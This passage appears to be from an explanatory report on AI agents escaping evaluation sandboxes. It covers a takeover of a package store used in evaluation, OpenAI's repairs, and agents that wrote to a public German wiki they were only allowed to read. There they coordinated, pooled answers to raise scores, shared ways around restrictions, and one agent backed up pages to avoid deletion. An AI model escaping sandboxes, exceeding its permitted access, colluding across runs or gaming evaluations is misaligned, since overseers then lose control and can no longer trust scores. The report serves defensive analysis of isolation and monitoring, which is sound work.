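| Slow discovery of gaps | Continuous testing of the boundaries by OpenAI's own models | The tests may miss a route |
| Slow response to alerts | Live monitoring, round-the-clock pages and the 30-minute rule | Someone still has to act until automatic shutdown is ready |

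Removing the store is the strongest of these repairs, but agents then need another way to get software, such as prebuilt images. OpenAI had already tried keeping the store and restricting how agents used it, and that lasted two days. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services.

The microVMs address the failure of 9 July, when agents moved from their containers into the surrounding virtual machine. They alone would not have prevented the takeover of 19 July, which started in the store's container rather than in an agent's sandbox. OpenAI therefore has to isolate its supporting services just as strongly.

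The second network layer is useful only if it doesn't depend on the first. OpenAI's existing outbound controls blocked agents' direct connections but treated the store as trusted. OpenAI says that under the new design, high-risk runs have no direct or transitive internet access, except through a cached service for specific workflows. Independent firewalls enforce the rule, and further controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. That cached service resembles WebCache, so it needs particularly careful testing.

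OpenAI had tested the original sandbox before the incident. The store changed several times after that. The agents kept trying new routes, while the defences stayed the same between repairs. Continuous testing is meant to find gaps before the evaluated agents do.

The first published results suggest that this testing is needed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes new offline environments and large-scale attacks on them by the company's strongest models. The testers' results include findings about escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks. Evaluators therefore can't assume that agents are isolated from one another just because they run in microVMs on a closed network.

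To test how much an agent's instructions matter, OpenAI also ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its commercial products. Agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, though this result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. These safeguards could make accidents much rarer, but an evaluation meant to measure a model's full ability may have to leave them off, and an agent can still ignore its instructions.

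By November, OpenAI was relying more on monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of the repairs, so the evidence that the repairs work comes from OpenAI.

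### The public wiki

OpenAI could shut down its package store, but it did not own the message board that other OpenAI agents had been using a few weeks earlier. That board was on DSEWiki, an old and nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. Wu and colleagues cite the roughly 18,000 posts that agents made there.

Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reconstructed the episode in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September. Their main evidence is the wiki's edit history, most of which is public. The agents appeared to be answering timed series of questions by looking things up on the web. The researchers believe OpenAI allowed the agents to read web pages but not write to them, and that the agents found a way to write anyway.

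The agents first wrote to DSEWiki on 24 May, when they posted links useful for their tasks. On 16 June they began to coordinate on a much larger scale and made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Many agents had received questions that others had already answered, so a post from one could directly raise another's score.

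The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong. Many gave themselves names that included "OpenAI", and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Minutes after an edit, the tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages usually requested the same page. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

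The agents' purpose is less certain. The researchers could read what the agents posted but not the reasoning behind it, and they don't know whether the runs were for training or evaluation. They believe this group of agents was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

| | Package store | DSEWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled it | OpenAI | An outside website |
| What agents were allowed to do | Install software | Read pages |
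| Boundaries that failed | All except the one around the scorer, where the agents' attempts had limited effect | Agent from agent, run from later run, and agent from the outside world |
| How it ended | Evaluation stopped on 20 July, after warnings in May and June | Activity almost stopped on 22 June, a day after the first visits from OpenAI's offices |
| Who could delete the messages | OpenAI | The wiki's administrator |

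OpenAI appears to have intervened quickly on the wiki, although the researchers infer this from visits to the site and the sudden drop in edits. Five days later, OpenAI's on-call staff found messages in the store and let the ExploitGym run continue. If the company did intervene deliberately on the wiki, it had recognised the problem there but did not apply the lesson to the ExploitGym run.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but regarded the wiki episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already disclosed. This distinction matters little for isolation, because in both cases runs that should have been independent exchanged information, which makes their scores unreliable.

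The agents' pages remained on the wiki after the agents were stopped. Its administrator had been deleting the pages by hand, in alphabetical order, and one agent made a backup under a name that would come last. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites, including a high-school chemistry wiki and two Polish technology workers' personal websites. According to Fortune (2026), researchers attributed the newly found activity to agents that were allowed to use the web and so had not needed to escape a sandbox.

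Most of OpenAI's July repairs would not have prevented this, because neither microVMs nor the removal of the package store stops agents from changing a public page. Blocking DSEWiki alone would have left the other sites available.

For web research, an evaluator can instead give each run a saved copy of the pages it needs, with no connection to the live sites. Agents could then read the wiki, but nothing they wrote would reach another run. If the task requires live pages, a proxy outside the sandbox should limit which sites the agent can contact and block requests that change them, though it can miss some that look like ordinary reading. The evaluator can also give each agent different questions, so that a leaked answer is less useful to the others.
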